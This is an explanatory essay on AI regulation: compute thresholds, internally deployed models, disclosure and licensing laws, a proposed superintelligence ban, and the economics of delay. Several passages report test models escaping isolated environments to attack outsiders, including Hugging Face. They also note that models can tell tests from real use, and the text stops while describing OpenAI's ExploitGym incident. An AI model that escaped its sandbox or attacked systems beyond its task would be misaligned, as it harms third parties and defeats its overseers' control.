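# Regulating or banning AI when the dangerous systems are hard to see

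## What does it mean to regulate or ban an AI system, and what can a regulator get wrong?

AI regulation is the set of laws and official orders that governments use to control how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The current debate centres on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Some rules only require a developer to publish information about such a model. Others forbid the developer to release it until someone has tested it. The strictest rule is a ban, a legal prohibition on building or using a whole class of AI systems. A ban that lawmakers intend to be temporary is called a moratorium or a pause.

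Whichever of these a government picks, it has to find the systems it wants to restrict and describe them in a legal text. Both are easier at some stages of a model's development and use than at others.

### The life of a model

When a large company builds a new model, its engineers begin with pre-training. They run enormous quantities of text, code and images through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. An outsider may notice the data centre and the chip orders but can't see the model itself, and won't know how much computing went into it unless the company reports the figure.

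Many AI rules depend on that figure through a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^25.

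Regulators use this number mainly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". But compute does allow early warning. On the Commission's reading of the EU's AI Act, a company should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The company may try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

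After pre-training, the company trains the model further in a stage called post-training, in which engineers show it worked examples of a task, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from this stage, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The two training stages also overlap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's account of a family of six open source language models, describes several rounds of "mid-training" between them that already included material on agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools. Readers know this because the developers chose to publish it. When a company keeps its methods private, outsiders cannot see the further training, even though it can turn one pre-trained model into several variants, which differ in training,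 tools, safeguards or computing time and may differ in how dangerous they are.

The company's own staff can then use the model, whether or not the company ever releases it. This is called internal deployment, and developers already use AI this way to write code and speed up research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that such models often run with fewer restraints than the public versions. Some are "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and some have permissions that no customer gets, such as launching new training runs. Yet customers, reviewers and rivals don't see internal use, so a regulator can't learn about it from them.

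Before release, the company tests the model, sometimes with outside evaluators, and the public mostly learns what the company puts in its summary. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers can miss a dangerous capability. Testing is also limited because, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), companies rarely run a model alone. They embed it in a pipeline of other models, data and software, and a failure can arise anywhere in that pipeline.

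An AI system is easier to observe after release, because users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. How much they can find out depends on the form of release. Customers of a closed model send requests to the company's servers, where the trained parameters stay. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them.

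Other people then change what the company built. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, or connect it to new tools. They may also use its answers to train a different model. This is called distillation, and it works even on closed models because it needs only their outputs. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

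The law has to decide who counts as the provider of a modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises them, an outside modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, while the original developer's own changes never produce a new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul acknowledged a related problem when she signed New York's AI law, which is that a developer may have limited knowledge of an incident if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model.

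### From disclosure to prohibition

The mildest restriction is a duty to disclose, which California adopted in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

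New York's version, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, has one clause that resembles a licence requirement. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the items the bill lists for that statement are names, addresses, owners and contact people, and none concerns what the model can do.

A duty to test goes further, particularly when the government does the testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give agencies up to 30 days' access to a model, but does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would make the review compulsory, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, and possibly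 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Developers would have to submit a model again after any substantial modification. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Under a licensing system, a developer may not act until an authority approves. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to the US Senate in May 2023 for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The 2023 Brookings essay *The three challenges of AI regulation* raised the standard objection that licensing protects companies that already hold a licence, because every challenger must first obtain one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "release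 gate", at which regulators would authorise deployment based on independent tests and could send a developer back for more training or more safeguards.

Other measures allow a model to exist but limit who may use it, or in what circumstances. The China FIREWALL Act, also before Congress, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a power to block unsafe models with a general duty of care. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a bill with a much narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if officials could foresee a disaster in the near future that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above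 $1 billion.

Some proposals go further and would pause or permanently ban development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for frameworks ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. William Lawrence of Michigan, an incoming member of Congress, has called for a pause on AI development. For now, the leading American companies have an accord, signed by their chief executives and Trump in September 2026, that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary.

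Most of these measures are selective regulation, meaning that they bind only some systems or developers. For instance, California requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report on internal use.

### Rules on development and rules on use

A development rule governs the training or building of a model, while a use rule governs its release, sale or application. The same instrument can serve either purpose. A licence, for example, may cover the training run or only the launch.

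Brookings argued for regulating how AI is used. A rule aimed at effects can treat AI in a video game differently from AI that could threaten critical infrastructure. Much of the law already exists, because fraud and discrimination remain illegal when someone commits them with AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues the opposite. A test before release comes too late if the model has already been stolen or accidentally released from the laboratory, and too early to catch dangers that arise only when someone later modifies it. The Centre therefore wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too risky to build.

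The choice between acting before training and waiting for release depends largely on what the regulator can know at each point. A regulator who acts before training has to judge a model that nobody can test yet, and so relies on proxies such as compute. One who waits for release can examine the actual model, but leaves the whole period of internal deployment unregulated. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar but broader "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

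What a law covers depends partly on how it defines its terms. In California's law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that uses its own model has not deployed it. The legislature had to add a separate requirement that large developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper found a wider gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill under which enforcement would begin only when a developer released a system externally.

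### The two errors

A regulator can restrict a harmless system, which deprives the public of its benefits, or miss a dangerous one. Brookings expected uniform rules to lead to both errors, saying they "will over-regulate in some instances and under-regulate in others".

Counting a regulator's errors requires a definition of "dangerous", and California's definition of catastrophic risk is usable. It covers a model that could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A system that falls short of this definition may still do lesser harm, but it counts as harmless here.

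Suppose there are ten systems, and two are dangerous in that sense. The regulator knows about all of them except one of the dangerous two, which a company runs internally and has told nobody about. Since the regulator cannot measure danger directly, it restricts every known system above a compute threshold. The restriction covers the dangerous system it knows about and three harmless ones.

| | Dangerous systems (2) | Harmless systems (8) |
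|---|---|---|
| **Restricted (4)** | 1, rightly restricted | 3, restricted in error |
| **Left free (6)** | 1, missed | 5, rightly left free |

The regulator has restricted one of the two dangerous systems, and three of its four restrictions are mistakes. If it banned all nine systems it knows about, the number of harmless systems under restriction would rise from three to eight, and the tenth system would remain unrestricted. If it instead had a perfect test and restricted only the dangerous system it can see, it would avoid all three mistakes, but the tenth system would still be unrestricted. Better drafting and better tests improve the regulator's choices only among the systems it knows about.

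The rule could also do worse than the table shows. If the visible dangerous system were a small model below the compute threshold, the rule would be mistargeted, restricting only harmless systems and missing both dangerous ones.

### Hidden, misjudged or changed

Arguments about "hidden" AI often run together three difficulties that call for different remedies.

The regulator may not know that a system exists, as with the tenth system in the example. Testing capacity is useless here because the regulator has nothing to test. Registration, inspection or protection for whistleblowers might help it find out about the system. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to conduct oversight but could only compel its disclosure through oversight. They also note that New York's registration requirement identifies developers but not the systems they use internally.

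In other cases the regulator knows the system exists but not what it can do. The developer may be withholding its test results, or may not know either, because tests have become so unreliable. The natural remedies are access to the model and better evaluation methods, though Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful.

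A regulator can also assess a system correctly, only for the system to change afterward. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which a few hostile training examples removed a model's safeguards, for possibly as little as $200. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) mentions open-weight models whose capabilities changed materially after fine-tuning that used far less than a third of the original compute. Kwon and Casper argue that systems inside a company tend to change continuously, with no release date to prompt a new assessment. A duty to reassess would help, but someone must decide how much change triggers it. California leaves that decision to each large developer, which describes its own test for a "substantially modified" model in its safety framework.

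A rule with gaps of this kind may still be worth having. Suppose that each of the two dangerous systems in the example has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, or just under 4 per cent together. A rule that stops only the visible one cuts the total to 2 per cent. This assumes that nobody reacts to the rule. Engineers, money and customers may move from the restricted system to the hidden one. This is an example of displacement, in which restricted work moves to places, firms or forms that the rule does not reach. Other developers may also decide that they are better off hiding their systems. If the hidden system's risk then rises above 4 per cent, the public would have been safer with no rule at all. The central question is therefore whether a rule that cannot reach every dangerous system still reduces danger or can add to it.

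## What are the arguments for and against restricting AI development?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill with Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would also halt the training of other highly capable systems, whether or not anyone had shown them to be dangerous. President Trump had taken a less restrictive approach in June with an executive order that left model-sharing voluntary.

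### The bill and the order

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill would pause the development of "advanced" systems, generally those trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would have no fixed length and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty.

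After the pause, a licensing system would require developers to submit plans before building and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and would extend to systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

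In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter. The Standard adds that prison would apply to people who recklessly breach certain provisions, while others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

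Neither version has become law, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill.

The Standard says Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before release. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, describes the licensing clause more exactly, as forbidding anyone to interpret the order as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. On that description, the clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still create a licence by statute. Koonin also reports that Trump had withdrawn a more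 ambitious draft because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. Even so, some of the president's senior economic advisers have argued that developers should release frontier models only after demonstrating that they are safe.

Some people in the AI industry also support more oversight. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump's resistance to it has put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and in September some employees endorsed the Sanders bill by name. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said he spoke only for himself and that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

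Some people who worry about the same dangers have not backed the bill. According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Among Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna has asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, while Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of her party's agenda from its first day.

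### Four premises for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that AI could do severe harm, that some of it would be irreversible, that developers would not bear all of it, and that work on safety is behind work on capability. Someone can accept all four claims and still doubt that a particular rule would help. But if any one is false, the case for acting before anyone has been hurt is much weaker.

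The evidence that AI could cause severe harm has become stronger recently. Sanders's office cited several incidents as grounds for the bill, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations from test environments. A Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. Nobody has reported that any of these incidents caused harm on the scale that California defines as catastrophic, but they show that current systems can attack outsiders that nobody told them to target.

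In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that governments should regulate how people use AI models, not how they develop them. He reasoned that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, so developing one is harmless and it cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. The 2026 incidents complicate this view because they happened during testing, before the public had access. Howard could correctly answer that testing a model with live tools is a kind of use. But rules on use would then have to cover what laboratories do before release, which is much of what supporters of development rules want.

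Another objection is that AI's harms are ordinary. The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), noted that job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity also accompanied earlier waves of information technology, and that the evidence for AI's benefits was much firmer than the evidence for its harms. That was a fair reading in early 2024, and for job losses and misinformation it may still be. But a record of ordinary harms is little guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe. Expert surveys are the usual substitute, and one that economists often cite has a median estimate of about 10 per cent for existential risk. This is a measure of opinion, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against. Still, the premise requires only that severe harm is possible, and few participants in the debate deny that.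 Koonin, who opposes limits on development, calls the concern warranted.

The reason to restrict AI early, instead of waiting and correcting mistakes, is that some releases can't be undone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if they clearly harm learning. Open-weight models are a plainer case, since a developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But a developer can switch off a closed model, so the argument doesn't hold for every release, which is a reason to treat open and closed models differently.

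A restriction can also be hard to undo. Howard worries that once a government has decided who may build powerful models, the companies it has chosen will be too strong for anyone to reverse the decision. A pause with an end date is easier to undo than a licensing board or the release of an open-weight model. The risk of irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a short pause than for permanent licensing, although the two often appear in the same bill, as they do here.

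The third premise, standard in economics, is that a company that profits from a risky product but pays for only part of the damage will take more risk than is good for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The obvious alternative to restriction is to make the company pay for the damage afterwards. In a separate National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Gans finds that this kind of liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. It also doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which systems are dangerous.

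Liability has limits, though. No company can pay out more than it owns, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than that. Victims also have to show whose system hurt them, which is difficult if the system was secret or someone else had modified it. A tax in advance avoids the first problem, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that taxes cannot achieve the best outcome when developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Liability looks like the better tool for moderate harms with a clear culprit, while the case for restricting in advance is strongest for disasters that no defendant could pay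 for.

The most telling support for safety work comes from Koonin, who opposes restriction. He writes that frontier systems do things their builders do not fully understand. He also thinks the market underfunds interpretability research, the study of what a neural network has learned and how it will behave, because everyone benefits from the findings and no single company can capture their value.

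A pause would not necessarily help. In one of the fictional scenarios in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post on how strict rules might backfire, the United States bans advanced AI and its safety researchers keep working on weak systems. Their results are useless when powerful systems arrive from abroad. Whether that would happen depends on how well safety methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. If they carry over well, a pause gives safety researchers time to catch up, but otherwise it delays both safety research and AI development and leaves the gap between them unchanged. As The Standard describes it, the pause in the Sanders bill would also forbid modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system, which would seem to rule out retraining one to make it safer. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities,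 but the department would not yet exist when the pause began.

### The economics of going slowly

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman give the most careful argument for delay. They model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the sectors that have adopted it suffer damage every year, and some of them can't switch back. Society can learn whether the disaster is coming only by waiting, and each year without one makes it a little less likely.

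A planner who cares about total output minus damage should then move a sector to the new technology only when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. In their numerical example, where the two technologies start out equally productive, the condition is:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output a sector gets this year by using the new technology (Q_N) instead of the old (Q_O). On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is what a sector that cannot switch back loses each year, forever. It equals the old technology's output plus damage of δ times the new technology's output, minus the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g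 converts this growing yearly loss into a present value.

This last step explains their most surprising result, that faster progress can be a reason to go more slowly. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2.6 per cent, a permanent stream of damage has a present value about 71 times the first year's damage. If growth rises to 3.8 per cent, the multiple is 500. The benefits also grow faster, but because growth is then so close to the discount rate, delaying them by a few years loses little of their value.

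Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, double the survey estimate, because they also want to count harms short of extinction. If it comes, it takes 20 years on average. Damage ranges across sectors from one to five times output, and half of the sectors that have adopted get stuck. The new technology adds either 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth, both within a published forecast for AI and other automation. Their formula then yields these figures:

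| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Best share of sectors using AI (0.6 points) | Best share of sectors using AI (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Private firms would adopt the technology much faster than is best for society, because each counts only the damage it expects to suffer itself. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count the square root of the social damage, so they treat damage of four times output as if it were twice output. With the slower growth rate, such firms would have adopted the technology in about 92 per cent of sectors by year 30, compared with the 29 per cent that would be best for society.

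They consider several remedies. A tax tailored to each sector could fully correct the problem, but the regulator would need to know the damage in every sector. A single tax would delay adoption in all sectors but couldn't change their order, and the most dangerous sector may well have the most to gain from adopting first. The third option is a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely when to adopt and the others wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this always improves on leaving firms alone.

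The model's advice concerns only the adoption of AI. A government could follow it and still let companies train whatever they liked, so the model supports staggered rules on use far more directly than it supports a ban on development. The model also has a single planner and no foreign rival.

The most important assumption is about how society learns of AI's harms, and Gans built his reply around it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns of harms at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use. Suppose, in his two-period setting, that AI brings a benefit of 1 each period, would do damage of 4 if it is harmful, and has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so in the second period society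 keeps AI only if it is safe, which is worth 0.63 if the future counts for 90 per cent of the present. The total is positive, so fast adoption is best despite the expected loss in the first period.

If nobody can undo the adoption, there is a 30 per cent chance of suffering the damage for a second period, which takes away another 0.81 and makes the total negative. Gans agrees that irreversibility restores the motive for precaution, but he finds that a small early rollout can still be worthwhile for what it reveals.

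The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. The bad news came from tests and did not require mass adoption, which is closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume. But the tests were possible only because companies had already built the models, so a halt to training would have prevented that learning too. Waiting is also reassuring only if society would hear about any harm. If developers concealed harm half the time, 20 years without reported harm would lower the probability of disaster from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under Acemoglu and Lensman's own figures.

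Changing other assumptions could also reverse the advice. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner, although some delay is still best. If regulation can prevent misuse directly, Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption may be right. They also stress that nobody knows the true values of their parameters, so the decades in the table should not be read as a timetable. The narrower lesson for policy is that delay is most valuable where damage would be large and permanent and where people would learn something by waiting.

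### The case against

Delaying AI development also delays its benefits. Koonin lists faster drug discovery, more accurate diagnosis, better weather forecasts and individual tutoring for schoolchildren. He thinks too many people, from oncologists to farmers, stand to gain from AI for any government to hold back its development for long. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. Gans cites research on medical implants in which patenting fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability.

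Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has spoken hopefully about medical breakthroughs himself. A pause on training above a threshold would leave narrower tools alone, and seemingly the models already on sale too, so the loss would be whatever benefits newer models would have added to those. Nobody can say in advance how large that loss would be. Acemoglu and Lensman find that little is lost by delay, but their result applies to output added up over a very long future, and someone who dies of a disease that a later model would have helped to cure gets nothing from that future. The objection shows that a pause would lose something, but not that the loss would be too great, particularly if the pause were short.

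Howard objects mainly to licensing, which he thinks would put dangerous power in a few hands. He argues that no one can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than they can guarantee that nobody will misuse a computer. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore end up forbidding direct access, and the public will get a restricted service while the company's own staff keep the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get the full version, either by stealing it or by spending the $100 million or so that training one cost in 2023. The licensing board would also hold back newcomers, and it might become one of the most powerful bodies in the world and an obvious target for capture by the companies it supervises.

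He would rather governments regulate high-risk applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open-source models so that many more people can find and fix the dangers. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* takes the same worry further with a scenario in which a licence requirement shuts down useful open-source models and three companies come to make most of what the United States manufactures.

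Much of this concentration happens without any licensing. Howard himself describes how companies with the full model use it to build the next one faster, and how Google's data brings it users who generate still more data. Companies also deploy models internally, often with fewer restraints than the public versions, as Kwon and Casper noted. This creates the gap in access that Howard fears, even in countries that don't license AI. His remedy is also hard to reconcile with the worry about irreversibility, because if an open model turns out to be dangerous, attackers and defenders both keep it. His argument is strongest against a permanent licence that established companies can easily obtain, and much weaker against a pause, which stops the leading companies first.

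Regulation might also use up safety researchers' time. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a fictional safety researcher who suspects that a new model has dangerous, unexplored capabilities. Her manager orders her to drop the question and fix the model's slightly weaker recognition of faces with tattoos or piercings, because the regulator won't approve the launch until she does. The rules predate the technique that worries her. In a companion story, a small team can't get approval for the computing time for a harmless interpretability experiment, while big companies and defence contractors get theirs by filling in a form designed around them.

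The post compares this to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, but offers no data on AI companies. It describes its stories as archetypes, not predictions. The mechanism is still believable, especially where a law names particular tests. A law can avoid it by requiring developers to find and report their own most serious risks, as California's does through safety frameworks. But this leaves much of the judgement to the developer. Alice might have lost her time to the launch even without a law, because her manager has already spent weeks shielding her from a boss who wants the product out.

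Koonin objects that no single jurisdiction can decide which AI capabilities exist, because researchers publish their methods, companies sell chips and rent out computing time, and dozens of countries are working on AI. He contrasts AI companies with banks, which can't escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work around or publish its model. In his view, a country that restrains its own developers slows down the ones it can watch, which helps developers it can't.

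This is the most serious objection, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Koonin draws. He writes that a bedroom can be a laboratory, and gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster. That is a capable model, but not a frontier one. Bengio and colleagues estimate that frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations can build at that scale, and several of the most important are American. Koonin evidently agrees that this matters, because he also recommends that the United States keep its lead at the frontier. If American companies lead, American law can slow progress at the frontier, at least until somebody else catches up, but it can't stop that progress permanently.

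Koonin accepts a good deal of other regulation. He would have developers report their models' capabilities and incidents confidentially to a government body that could require fixes. He supports international agreements on a few narrow uses, such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. He objects to attempts to stop capable AI from existing, and the strength of that objection depends on what other countries would do.

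### Would a rival build it anyway?

The most common argument against restriction is that if we don't build superintelligence, a rival will. This idea is behind Trump's remark that "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", made in the same week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The argument is a prediction about the rival's behaviour, though people tend to present it as a fact. It could be wrong, because the rival may be unable to build the system, may choose not to, or may go ahead only because it expects us to.

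An American company may object that if it slows down, another will overtake it. A law that binds both companies addresses that concern, which is one of the better arguments for legislation over voluntary restraint. But no legislature can bind a foreign government, and Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home until there is an international agreement.

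Stopping can reduce risk even if the prediction is true and the rival builds the system anyway. If one country stops and the other carries on exactly as before, an accident that would hurt both becomes less likely, just as it did when a rule stopped only one of two dangerous systems. If each country's project carries the same 2 per cent yearly risk, stopping one makes an accident more likely only if the rival becomes reckless enough to push its own risk above 4 per cent. If there were also a one-in-four chance that the rival would stop too, its risk if it continued would have to pass about 5.3 per cent.

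Governments fear falling behind other countries as well as accidents. Koonin argues that a lead in AI brings advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and logistics, so a country that holds back accepts a strategic disadvantage. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone can control the system. Trump's remark makes sense if the winner can. Sanders thinks the companies are already losing control, and if he is right, the first country to build superintelligence would gain nothing by being first. The strategic argument is therefore strongest for systems that are powerful but manageable, and weakest for those the bill would ban permanently.

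Koonin draws his evidence about how rivals behave from earlier agreements. Governments signed climate treaties and missed their targets. Signatories have repeatedly violated the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and non-proliferation efforts slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. He concludes that countries comply when doing so requires little sacrifice and defect when it requires more. This is good evidence against trusting promises. But slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was worthwhile, and we can't infer from any of these cases what Chinese laboratories would do if American ones paused.

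If the leading AI developer paused, developers who are behind might slow down too. They learn from the leader's published methods and can train their own models on its outputs through distillation, so a pause would leave them with less new work to copy. But it would also give them a chance to take the lead, and American researchers who lost their work might go abroad, as they do in one scenario in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

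The rival's motives matter too. If a government would rather build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, unilateral restraint won't persuade it to stop, and its promise to stop would be unreliable. When both sides think that way, they are in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. But a government may fear the technology and race only because it fears losing the race even more. Two such governments are in a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same. The two situations look identical from outside because everyone is racing in both.

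One way to learn whether a rival would hold back or build regardless is to offer it a deal. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits that include a ban on superintelligence, and Khanna and Steinhauser also called for an agreement between the two. A country could legislate a pause that takes effect only when its rival adopts one. A rival that wanted to hold back would have a reason to accept, so a refusal would be evidence that it meant to build anyway. Acceptance would be harder to interpret, since a government that planned to continue in secret would also sign.

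## Which dangerous AI systems can a regulator not see?

Regulators know least about the AI systems that companies deploy internally and may never sell. Even when a regulator knows about a model, tests may not show how it will behave. Reporting rules can help regulators learn about hidden models, but developers can't report behavior they don't know about.

### Why internal use leaves few traces

Customers, researchers and journalists never see how a company uses its AI systems internally, so outsiders learn only what the company tells them. This is true even if the company has no secret data centres and doesn't want to deceive anyone. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in other dangerous industries get access much earlier. American nuclear inspectors work inside power stations and see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies submit their clinical trial plans before testing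 begins.

An internal model has fewer restraints than the public versions, and it may be able to run code on the developer's servers, direct other AI systems or change the code they depend on. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite its instructions and make it harmful, by accident or on purpose. Companies also use these models to build the next ones. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 remark by Dario Amodei that AI was writing about 90 per cent of Anthropic's code.

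An employee may still raise the alarm, or a victim may notice an attack. In July 2026 a victim noticed an attack but could not tell whose models were responsible.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent (a copy of a model working with software tools) has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The two models that took part in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form, and a research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

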